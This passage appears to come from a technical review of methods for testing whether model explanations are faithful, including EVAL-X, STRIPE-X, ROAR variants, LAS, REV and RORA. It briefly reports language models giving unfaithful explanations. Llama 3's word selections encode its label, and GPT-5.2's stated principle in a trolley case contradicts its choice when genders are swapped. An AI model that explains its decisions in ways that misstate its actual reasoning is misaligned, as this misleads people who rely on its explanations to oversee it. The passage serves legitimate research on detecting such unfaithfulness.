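EVAL-X with log-probabilities is a weak detector. An explanation gets the highest score only if the highlighted values predict the label exactly as well as the whole input does. Nothing else in the input can then improve the prediction, and neither can the explainer's choice of features, because the explainer computes that choice from the input.

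The earlier example with three features shows why EVAL-X is not a strong detector. In that example, x₃ decides whether the label follows x₁ or x₂. The table gives the scores a perfect evaluator would assign. The last column gives the score under STRIPE-X, the fix Puli and colleagues propose.

| Highlighted features | Encodes? | Accuracy | EVAL-X (log-probability) | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
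| x₃ and the feature it points to | No | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the feature that x₃ points to | Yes | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always x₁ | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always x₃ | No | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The encoding explanation scores below the best explanation but above both constant ones. If the tester allows only one feature, the encoding explanation gets the highest EVAL-X score available. This limit matters in practice because users usually want short explanations.

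The accuracy column is worse because it doesn't separate the first two rows at all. An evaluator that receives only x₁ is underconfident when x₃ = 1, but its answer is right just as often. Puli and colleagues confirmed in simulations that accuracy, and a related measure that depends only on how the evaluator ranks the inputs, can give encoding explanations the top score. Hsia and colleagues attacked those two measures, but their experiments don't show whether log-probabilities would have exposed the word lists. Anyone using EVAL-X should report log-probabilities alongside accuracy.

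### Charging for the code

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (average of I(E_v; y | x_v = a)).

E_v again records whether the explainer chose exactly the set v. The term in brackets, which Puli and colleagues call ENCODE-METER, measures how much information that choice adds about the label once the values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the example, it is about 0.10 nats for the encoding explanation (one bit is 0.69 nats). With α = 20, which they use in all their experiments, the penalty is about 2.04.

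The threshold is the score for predicting the label without any input, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below this threshold, so a lower STRIPE-X score indicates encoding.

Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X is a strong detector when α is large enough, but the α required depends on the explanations being compared. For any fixed α, a code that carries little enough information can go undetected. With two equally common classes and α = 20, STRIPE-X is guaranteed to detect codes that carry more than about 0.035 nats (a twentieth of a bit), provided it is calculated exactly.

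Computing the penalty requires a second network, which receives the highlighted values and predicts which set of features the explainer chose. It makes this prediction once with the label and once with a dummy value instead. If the label improves the prediction, the choice and the label are connected in a way that the values don't explain. The penalty averages the divergence between the two predictions, using labels sampled from the evaluator. The second network must be retrained for each explainer.

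On the pictures that combine a coloured patch with two animal photographs, the estimated scores were:

| Highlighted parts | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same photograph | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the photograph that the colour points to | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The one patch that best fits the full prediction | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
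| A colour patch whose position gives the answer | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

STRIPE-X scored all three encoding explanations below the threshold of −0.69, while EVAL-X ranked two of them above the constant explanation. STRIPE-X also flagged REAL-X when REAL-X could select only one patch.

The test also detected encoding in Llama 3's explanations of its film-review judgements, which nobody had designed to encode. Their EVAL-X score was −0.497, comfortably above the threshold, so EVAL-X alone would not have flagged them. ENCODE-METER was 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was −2.78. The prompt instructed the model to include all the words it looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. The result is therefore clear evidence that these explanations encode, but weaker evidence about what the model would do if instructed only to include every word it looked at.

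### A probability for every set of features

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X both depend on an estimate of the label's probability given any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. A digit image has about 10²³⁶ subsets. The ideal fill that Ellinson and colleagues describe has the same difficulty, because it requires the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones for every subset.

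The error can be large even in a simple case like the animal pictures. The colour and the right photograph together determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would give that explanation a score of 0. The trained evaluator, a 34-layer network with 8,000 training pictures, gave it −0.34, about halfway to the score for having no information about the label.

Errors of this kind can also reward bad explanations. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that wrongly outputs "1" when its only input is a certain noise feature, and "0" when its only input is a different one. An explainer that highlights the first feature for inputs labelled 1 and the second for inputs labelled 0 gets a perfect score without highlighting anything relevant. The attack that searches for a convenient word works the same way when the evaluator is wrong about that word.

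One way to reduce the error is to train the evaluator only on masks that the explainer produces, but to assign them to inputs at random. Puli and colleagues did this for STRIPE-X. Because the masks are shuffled, the evaluator still can't learn to predict the label from the mask, and it no longer has to extrapolate from inputs with half their features hidden to inputs with only a few visible. But each explainer then needs its own evaluator, so small differences between explainers may reflect differences between their evaluators.

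Shuffling doesn't solve the problem for STRIPE-X's second network, which has to predict the explainer's choice. The animal pictures had only four patches, and the Llama 3 analysis covered only the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 of 10,000 reviews. But keeping the top 10% of pixels in a heatmap produces a different mask for nearly every photograph, and a network can't learn how likely a mask is from a single example. Testers could first group pixels into a few large regions, but they would then miss any code that relies on details smaller than those regions.

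## What the retrained model can use that the original did not

Even if the mask reveals nothing about the class, a retrained model can predict the class correctly from information that the explained model never used. Its accuracy then reflects what the data contain, but the test still uses that accuracy to score the explainer.

### Two copies of one clue

Suppose a hospital's table records each patient's temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, along with many unrelated columns. A model predicts an infection that half of the patients have, and temperature alone is enough for 90% accuracy. Training happened to put all the weight on the Celsius column, so the model ignores the Fahrenheit one. A correct explanation gives Celsius a high score and Fahrenheit zero.

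In a removal test, the tester replaces every value in the Celsius column with the column's average and retrains the model. The new model learns to use the Fahrenheit column and is again right 90% of the time. Because accuracy hasn't fallen, the correct explanation fails the test.

| Columns removed | Accuracy of the explained model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 50% | 90% |
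| Fahrenheit | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

An explainer that wrongly selects the Fahrenheit column gets the same score as the correct one. An explainer that selects both columns gets the best score, even though the model used only one. Keeping the selected features instead of removing them doesn't help, because a new model reaches 90% accuracy with either column. In this example, only the accuracy of the explained model shows which column it used.

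Song and colleagues prove that, in a two-feature case, processing a heatmap can improve its ROAR score even when the processing erases all the information the heatmap contains about the model.

Exact copies are rare in real tables, but strongly correlated columns are common, and which one a model relies on more can depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. In their example, a credit model's inputs include income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed, income can rank as the top feature in about half and the ratio in the other half. Each explanation may be correct for its own model. The retrained model in a ROAR test comes from another such run, so it might have relied more on the other column even if the tester had removed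 nothing.

The type of model affects how unevenly attribution is split between correlated features. In the idealised analysis by Caraker and colleagues, gradient-boosted trees give the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of its partner, where ρ is the correlation between them, or about 2.8 times as much when ρ = 0.8. Linear models with a penalty that pushes weights to zero can drop one feature entirely, while random forests come close to an even split. Chen and colleagues likewise found that Shapley values that ignore correlations recovered more of the true genes when the model spread its weight over correlated genes. Redundancy is therefore likely to do the most damage with sparse models.

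### Recomputing the explanation after every round

Hooker and colleagues advised recomputing attributions after each retraining only for the simplest trees, and considered it unnecessary for neural networks. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) recompute them after each retraining for neural networks that classify text, a method they call Recursive ROAR.

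For example, an explainer might rank "great" first and "movie" second in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Ordinary ROAR replaces both words with a mask token, but a new model trained on the masked reviews can still use "liked" to tell that the review is positive. Recursive ROAR masks only "great" at first, trains a new model on the masked reviews, and computes that model's attributions. The new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful explainer ranks "liked" first, and Recursive ROAR masks it next while keeping "great" masked.

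The same procedure works on the temperature table. Suppose the table has eight unrelated columns besides Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the tester removes one column per round. Recursive ROAR removes Celsius, retrains, finds that the new model uses Fahrenheit, and removes it. Accuracy falls to 50% after two rounds. Ordinary ROAR also removes Celsius first, but the other nine columns all score zero, so it removes Fahrenheit at a random point, in the sixth round on average.

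Madsen and colleagues checked this on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, where four of the 16 features carry the same signal. They used the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR's curve was identical to the curve for the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR's was worse.

Recursion removes all the copies, but it doesn't show which one the original model used. An explainer that named Fahrenheit for the original model and Celsius for its successor would produce the same curve as the correct explainer. From the second round on, the attributions describe new models. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say their test evaluates an architecture, not one particular trained model.

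They ran it on eight datasets with an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and then pools the words using attention weights, and with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Each round masked another 10% of the words. Their summary score is the area between the random-masking curve and the explainer's curve, divided by the area between the random-masking curve and the performance with every word masked. An explainer scores 100% if performance falls immediately to that level and 0% if the explainer does no better than random masking. The table gives the scores (%) for four of the datasets.

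| Dataset | Network | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (diabetes) | LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Health records (diabetes) | RoBERTa | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
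| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Three-fact questions (bAbI-3) | LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| Three-fact questions (bAbI-3) | RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No explainer is best in every case. Integrated gradients ranked first for RoBERTa on sentence pairs but did worse than random masking for the LSTM on the same data. It also needs about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, which often beat it. Some margins of error are wide, particularly for the diabetes records and the three-fact questions, but the reversals on sentence pairs are far too large to be noise.

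Recursion mattered most for the diabetes records, which average about 2,200 words and contain a lot of repetition. On these records, the plain gradient did no better than random masking under ordinary ROAR, but clearly beat it for both networks under Recursive ROAR.

Madsen and colleagues argue that an explainer which fails to beat random masking in the recursive test is unfaithful, whereas the same result under ordinary ROAR would be inconclusive. This seems too strong when each round masks 10% of the words, because many of those words can be unimportant and the attributions aren't recomputed until the round ends. When they instead masked one word per round, using the plain gradient to choose it, RoBERTa's score on the three-fact questions fell to 30% after ten words. With rounds of 10%, it was still 65% after about 30 words. Masking one word at a time takes far too much computation for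 long texts, but a tester who sees no fall in score should at least repeat the first few rounds with smaller steps.

The recursive test also leaks information about the label, because Madsen and colleagues compute the attributions for the true label. Masking can remove "bad" from negative reviews and leave it in positive ones, so the retrained model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. A later round can remove the remaining "bad", but only if the explainer ranks it highly enough. RoBERTa's score on the three-fact questions rose slightly at around 60% masking, which should not happen if the only change is that more words are missing.

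### Features with negative scores

Cai and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the sign issue, for tasks with many classes. ROAR removes features with strongly negative scores last, so the retrained model can use them as evidence for the class they counted against in the original model.

Their definition starts from two separate sets of features, S₁ and S₂. For a class y, S₁ is primary evidence and S₂ is secondary evidence if

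I(S₁; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂; y\*) > I(S₂; y),

where y\* is some other class. In words, both sets are informative about y, S₁ is the more informative of the two, and S₂ tells more about y\* than about y. In handwritten digits, the bar at the top of a 7 could be primary evidence for a 7. The long stroke could be secondary evidence, since it fits a 1 even better.

Their theorem is that highest-first removal increases the information that secondary evidence carries about y. Suppose that, in 1,000 pictures with 100 of each digit, a particular stroke appears in all the 1s, in 80 of the 7s and in no other digit. The stroke scores positively in the 1s, so it is removed there. It scores negatively in the 7s, so it remains only in those 80 pictures.

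| | 7s with the stroke | 1s with the stroke | Chance of a 7, given the stroke | Information about "7 or not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 80 | 100 | 44% | 0.15 bits |
| After removal | 80 | 0 | 100% | 0.33 bits |

The extra information comes from the removal rule, not from any change to the 7s. The rule has made the stroke a marker for pictures in which the explainer was explaining a 7. The sign problem is therefore similar to mask leakage, although here the clue is in pixels that remain visible. The proof assumes that the feature disappears from every picture of one class and survives in every picture of the other. Real heatmaps are noisier, so the theorem shows how the distortion arises but not how large it is in a given test.

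A negative score can be correct even for a feature that raises the classifier's raw output for a class. The classifier's last step, the softmax, turns the raw outputs for all classes into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose the outputs for "7" and "1" start equal and the other classes are negligible. If a stroke adds 1 to the output for "7" and 3 to the output for "1", the probability of a 7 falls from 50% to 12%. An explainer of that probability should give the stroke a negative score. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Blue patches on the object in a heatmap, which mark negative scores, therefore don't prove that the explainer is wrong.

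An earlier paper, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), compared explainers using 21 measures and left out retraining because it can mislead in some situations. Its keep and removal tests separately cover features that raise the output, features that lower it, and features ranked by absolute score.

### Keeping features and updating less of the model

The most direct fix is to remove inputs by absolute score, as described earlier. But this doesn't solve redundancy, because a copy that the original model doesn't use has a score near zero, whether positive or negative.

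Cai and colleagues therefore prefer keep-and-retrain. In the temperature table, a correct explainer keeps Celsius and accuracy stays at 90%, so the duplicate column does not distort the result.

They also propose two ways to reduce the computation. Keep-and-fine-tune starts from the explained model's weights and continues training on a fifth of the altered training images. The second method updates only the last layer, which combines the features computed by earlier layers into class scores, and uses a tenth of the images. If it also runs for a tenth of the epochs (passes through the data), it processes a hundredth as many images as full retraining, hence the paper's hundredfold saving. In the experiments, the last layer got 10 epochs, while full training took 30, 80 or 300 depending on the network. By that count, the saving ranged from 30-fold to 300-fold. With either method, the tester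 also needs attributions for far fewer training images.

The table gives accuracies (%) with 90% of the pixels removed. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes. Higher accuracy is better in the keep tests, and lower is better in the removal test.

| Test | Dataset | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, full retraining | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
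| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| Keep, last layer only | MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |
| Remove by magnitude, last layer only | MNIST | 32.9 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

In the keep tests, integrated gradients came first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient third on every dataset. Fine-tuning the whole network gave the same order. In the removal test, however, SmoothGrad did slightly worse than the plain gradient on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 no explainer beat random removal at this level.

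On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues updated only the last layer of two models, ResNet-50 and SwinT (a transformer-based image classifier). They also added three explainers: gradient times input, expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over many baselines) and smoothed integrated gradients (integrated gradients with noise added along the path). These are the keep-test accuracies (%).

| Explainer | ResNet-50, 50% removed | ResNet-50, 90% removed | SwinT, 50% removed | SwinT, 90% removed |
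|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 8.0 |
| Plain gradient | 32.4 | 13.1 | 43.3 | 7.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.9 | 18.1 | 42.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient × input | 43.4 | 15.6 | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 50.1 | 24.7 | 52.0 | 9.9 |
| Expected gradients | 49.0 | 22.1 | 65.3 | 19.4 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 56.1 | 35.6 | 68.5 | 42.9 |

On SwinT, integrated gradients was barely better than random at 90%. In the removal test at 50%, it was worse than random, with an accuracy of 48.0% compared with 45.4% for random removal. Its heatmaps often gave high scores to empty regions of the picture.

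Cai and colleagues suggest two causes, both involving the straight path from the baseline to the image. The network's output may hardly change along most of the path, so most of the averaged gradients are uninformative. That would explain why integrated gradients did little better than the gradient multiplied by the input, which uses a single point. Alternatively, features may cancel each other out. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², the two inputs are equal everywhere on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so every gradient is zero and both features get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the points off the straight line, which may be why the smoothed version did so well.

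### Does the new ranking show that the test works?

Cai and colleagues defend their tests partly by noting that the results match theory. Integrated gradients has the strongest theoretical basis of the three explainers in the small experiments, so they expected it to do best, and in the keep tests it did. But this assumes part of what the test is meant to establish. The theory requires, for instance, that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, but it doesn't imply that the top tenth of the pixels should be the most useful to a new classifier. And when integrated gradients failed on SwinT, the researchers looked for the fault in the explainer and not in the test. They may well be right, but agreement with an expectation can't support a test if disagreement never counts against it. The results of Madsen and colleagues are another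 reason not to assume that integrated gradients is superior.

Filling removed pixels with the explainer's own baseline may also have helped integrated gradients in these experiments. Suppose the baseline is black and the picture is a white digit on a black background. Integrated gradients gives the background a score of zero, so a keep test keeps pixels from the digit first. The plain gradient can score background pixels highly, but keeping them adds nothing because the fill is also black. An explainer could get much of this advantage just by preferring pixels that differ from the baseline, so a ranking by that difference alone, with no access to the model, would be a useful control.

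Keep tests have their own weakness, because they reward explanations that encode the prediction in their choice of features. SmoothGrad's results on CIFAR-10 show how hard this is to rule out. A network retrained on the tenth of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 83.5% accuracy, and one retrained on the lowest-ranked tenth reached 84.2%, while a random tenth gave 63.3%. Hooker and colleagues found the same pattern for integrated gradients on ImageNet. The sign problem could explain this pattern, because strongly positive and strongly negative pixels may both lie on the object. Mask leakage could also explain it. The keep score can't distinguish between the two, so a high score also needs the masks-only check described earlier.

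Cai and colleagues also suggest checking whether accuracy is higher after keeping the top-ranked features than after removing them, as it should be for an effective explainer. DiffROAR makes the same comparison. In their full-retraining results, integrated gradients passes on all three small datasets, with margins of 2.0 points on MNIST, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on STL-10. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST, where their margins of 5.5 and 8.0 points are larger than that of integrated gradients. The MNIST comparison is not quite fair, because integrated gradients had already matched the accuracy on intact images and had no room to improve. Still, the check supports the ranking on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 better than the appeal to theory does.

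Keeping features doesn't entirely remove the sign problem either. A keep test with signed scores deletes the most negative features first, and these can be highly relevant. This may be why SmoothGrad did so badly on the ResNet-50 at low levels of removal. Deleting the 10% of pixels that it ranked lowest reduced accuracy to 50.5%, compared with 60.9% for random deletion. SmoothGrad only overtook random deletion at the 70% level, so the problem isn't visible in the 90% results alone.

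### How far freezing the layers closes the gap

Updating only the last layer brings the test closer to the explained model, because the new layer can only recombine features that the frozen layers already compute. If the earlier layers of the infection model don't use the Fahrenheit column, a new last layer can't use it either. Removing Celsius then lowers accuracy to 50%, so the correct explanation scores well.

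Networks often compute features that hardly affect their answers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures whose background, water or land, always matched the bird. On test pictures with mismatched backgrounds, accuracy fell as low as 38.4%, so the network was relying heavily on the background. On plain grey backgrounds, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped it recognise birds.

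In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used no pretraining. Each picture had an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, and the halves always agreed during training. When the halves disagreed at test time, the network classified pictures by the top half and got none of the worst-affected group right. But after its last layer was retrained on pictures in which the halves varied independently, the network could classify the bottom half accurately when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing.

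A removal test would give the wrong result in both cases. When the tester removes the background or the top half, which a correct explanation marks as important, the last layer uses the bird or the bottom half instead. Accuracy then stays high, as it did after full retraining in the temperature example. With the birds, it stays high even without retraining, because the network uses the bird once the background is gone. Freezing the layers limits the new model to what the explained model computes, but that can include much more than what determined the explained model's answers.

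How much more the retrained model can use than the original depends on the task. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) combined digits with CIFAR photographs and retrained the last layer of a network that had learned to rely on the digits. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 68.1%, well short of the 87.8% baseline. Some of the information in the photographs had apparently not reached the last layer, so freezing the earlier layers would have prevented part of the switch from digits to photographs.

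Freezing also brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, full retraining reached 78.6% accuracy on MNIST and 63.3% on CIFAR-10, while retraining only the last layer reached 32.9% and 19.1%. The images still contained most of the usable information, but the frozen layers couldn't extract it. Low accuracy in a last-layer test is therefore meaningful only when compared with the accuracy after random removal at the same level, preferably in patches of a similar shape.

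Running the test with frozen layers and with full retraining on the same altered images can help identify redundancy. If removing the top-ranked features lowers accuracy much more than removing random ones with frozen layers, but not with full retraining, the data probably contain redundant evidence that the explained model never learned to compute. If accuracy stays high in both versions, the tester still can't tell a wrong explanation from a correct one whose evidence had a backup inside the network.

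## Student models that read the explanation when they are tested

Removing features tests an explanation only if the explanation points to parts of the input. An explanation written in sentences mostly uses words that aren't in the input, so there is nothing to remove. Researchers instead use a simulation test, in which they train a student model, called the simulator, to predict the explained model's output from the input and the explanation. The more often the simulator is right on new inputs, the better the explanation. The simulator is given the explanation at test time too, unlike students that are given explanations only in training.

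### An explanation that repeats the answer

A language model was given a multiple-choice question about where John found an old water hose, with the options garden shed, hardware store and garage. Its explanation was "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". A simulator that reads this will predict "garage", but the explanation gives no real reason for the choice. An explainer that always wrote "the answer is" followed by the model's answer would get a perfect score.

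The example comes from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a score, LAS, that corrects for two ways a simulator can succeed without a good explanation. The simulator may be able to predict the output from the input alone, or the explanation may reveal the output.

Their simulator was T5-Base, a small language model. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the same simulator could also work from just one of them. At test time it makes three predictions for each example:

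1. From the input and the explanation together.
2. From the input alone. The gain for the example is 1 if only the first prediction is right, −1 if only this one is right, and 0 otherwise.
3. From the explanation alone. If this prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking.

The researchers then average the gain within each group and give the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations).

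The following figures for 100 questions are invented.

| Explanations | Questions | Right from input alone | Right from input and explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 92 | +22 points |

The simulator is right 92% of the time, 22 points above the input-only baseline. LAS is lower, at (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points, because explanations that don't give the answer away count for half of the score. They are only a fifth of the data, and they reduce the simulator's accuracy by 10 points.

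An explanation can leak the answer and still be good, because a clear reason for an answer usually makes the answer obvious. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and about 97% of the time on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

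### What the 2020 experiments found

The explained models were also versions of T5. Some wrote an explanation from the question alone, while others wrote one to support a given answer. In some cases a single network both chose the answer and wrote the explanation, and in others one network wrote explanations and a second used them to choose the answer. The table gives the simulator's accuracy (%) and LAS (points).

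| Source of the explanations | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, LAS | SNLI, accuracy | SNLI, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 | 98.4 | 4.3 |
| Two networks, answer given | 88.5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 6.7 |
| Two networks, question only | 82.2 | 3.8 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
| One network, answer given | 92.3 | −1.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| One network, question only | 81.1 | −7.1 | 93.7 | −15.8 |

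On CommonsenseQA, the explanations that gave the simulator its highest accuracy had a LAS of about zero. Ranking by accuracy alone would have put them above the human explanations. In both designs, explanations written for a given answer did better than those written from the question alone.

The researchers also acted as the simulator on 600 examples. Their judgements of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but the gains for individual examples agreed less well (0.29). Crowdworkers' quality ratings correlated poorly with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, which is another reason not to use human ratings as a test of faithfulness.

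### When nearly every explanation leaks

Equal weighting becomes a problem when one group is tiny. Suppose the invented table had 97 leaking explanations and 3 non-leaking ones. Each non-leaking explanation would count about 32 times as much as a leaking one, and changing whether the simulator gets one of those three right would move LAS by about 17 points. If every explanation leaked, the formula would divide by zero. Real results have the same weakness: on the SNLI development set, the 95% interval for one explainer was 2.7 ± 8.6 points.

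The grouping is also rough because both tasks had three possible answers. A simulator that was given meaningless explanations and guessed at random would be right a third of the time, and the explanations in those cases would count as leaking.

LAS also depends on the simulator. When the simulator was RoBERTa-Large, another language model, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, object to this because the same model and explanation can get two different faithfulness scores. They also point out that an explanation can leak the label without stating it. On SNLI, "A is a B" usually goes with one label and "A is not a B" with another, so a simulator can often infer the label from the sentence pattern alone.

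Their own test rewrites the input according to the explanation and queries the explained model, without using a simulator. If the explanation is that a dog is an animal, the test replaces "the dog is barking at the girl" with "the animal is barking at the girl" and checks whether the model's answer fits that logic. This avoids the leak, but it works only when the explanation states a simple relation that the tester can use to substitute words in the sentence.

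### REV subtracts a restatement

Two later scores for written explanations measure information instead of accuracy. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) starts from a deliberately empty explanation that combines the question and the answer in one sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, that sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A real explanation should add information beyond this.

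They fine-tune one language model to predict the answer y from the restatement b, and another to predict it from b and the explanation r together. The score is

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b),

where g and g′ are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. If the restatement alone gives it a probability of 0.4 and the explanation raises this to 0.8, REV is about 0.69. An explanation that only repeats the answer should score about zero, and one that points to another answer should score below zero. The average over many examples estimates "usable" information, meaning the information that this type of model can extract. Mutual information has no such limit.

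On a version of CommonsenseQA, carefully written human explanations scored 0.79, and explanations that a model wrote for the right answer scored 0.78. When the model had to choose its own answer, explanations it wrote after answering scored 0.58 and those it wrote before answering scored 0.56. Crowdworkers ranked the four sources in the same order as these scores, while LAS reversed the last two. On SNLI even the human explanations scored only 0.08, because most of them followed a template such as "A implies B" and gave no reason.

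REV can be high for a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues scored the step-by-step reasoning of two large models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its reasoning had an average REV of 0.92. LaMDA answered only 59% correctly, but its average was 0.99. Each model's scores were similar for right and wrong answers, and most of the reasoning supported whatever answer the model gave.

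When the baseline already determines the answer, the model g′ is almost certain without the explanation, so even an excellent explanation has little to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *RORA* and add that REV's models receive the restatement but not the original question. An explanation that copied the question therefore scored 0.436 in their experiments.

### RORA makes the leaking words useless

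RORA's baseline is the question alone. The score is the log-probability of the answer given the question and the explanation, minus its log-probability given just the question. Without further steps, "The answer is True" would do extremely well, so Jiang and colleagues train the evaluating model to ignore the words that leak:

1. They train a very simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Because it can't follow an argument, it relies on giveaway words. Integrated gradients, averaged over the whole dataset, identifies these words.
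2. A language model rewrites the giveaway words once for each possible answer. Ideally, every explanation in the "True" version of the dataset then ends with "The answer is True", whatever the right answer is, and every one in the "False" version ends with "The answer is False". The rest of each explanation stays mostly the same.
3. They train the evaluating model on all versions together, with a penalty if the best predictor for one version isn't also the best for the others. The giveaway words no longer distinguish right from wrong answers, so the model has to use the rest.

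Blanking out the giveaway words would bring back a form of mask leakage. In pilot experiments, models could infer from the grammar around a gap that the missing word was probably "not".

The main test used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each take several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A good metric should give the first two columns similar scores and the last two far lower ones.

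| Score | Human explanation | Human explanation plus the answer | Restated question and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without the three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Without the three steps, an explanation that only states the answer scores 0.673, almost all of the 0.69 nats of information in a true-or-false question with equally likely answers. The steps remove nearly all of this gain and barely change the human explanation's score. The bare answer gets the highest REV score, probably because the restatement doesn't contain the word "True". LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation in them leaked the answer.

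RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as crowdworkers did, with GPT-4 first. For individual explanations, its correlation with the human ratings was a modest 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. The method can only neutralise leaks that the simple model finds, so a hint that requires some understanding of the text would remain. Very large penalty values also pushed all scores towards zero.

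Neither REV nor RORA measures faithfulness as such. REV's models learn from correct answers and human explanations, and the four language models in the RORA comparison received the answer and had to justify it. A fluent justification of an answer the model did not produce can therefore score well. LAS at least measures whether the explanation helps predict the explained model's own answer.

### Asking about a different input

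Researchers can also make restating the answer useless by telling the simulator the answer from the start and asking about a similar input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this counterfactual simulation from the forward simulation described so far.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it on 18 language models. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The simulator then predicts the model's answer for a real patient who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

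(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Each model's explanations were also more useful than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to a wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car drive on into four men by citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

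These simulators were prompted large language models with no training on the explained model's outputs, so a capable simulator can do the task itself and ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested forward simulation on text classifiers, using equal numbers of inputs that the classifier had got right and wrong. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Simulators that knew only the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Giving simulators explanations added little to their scores.

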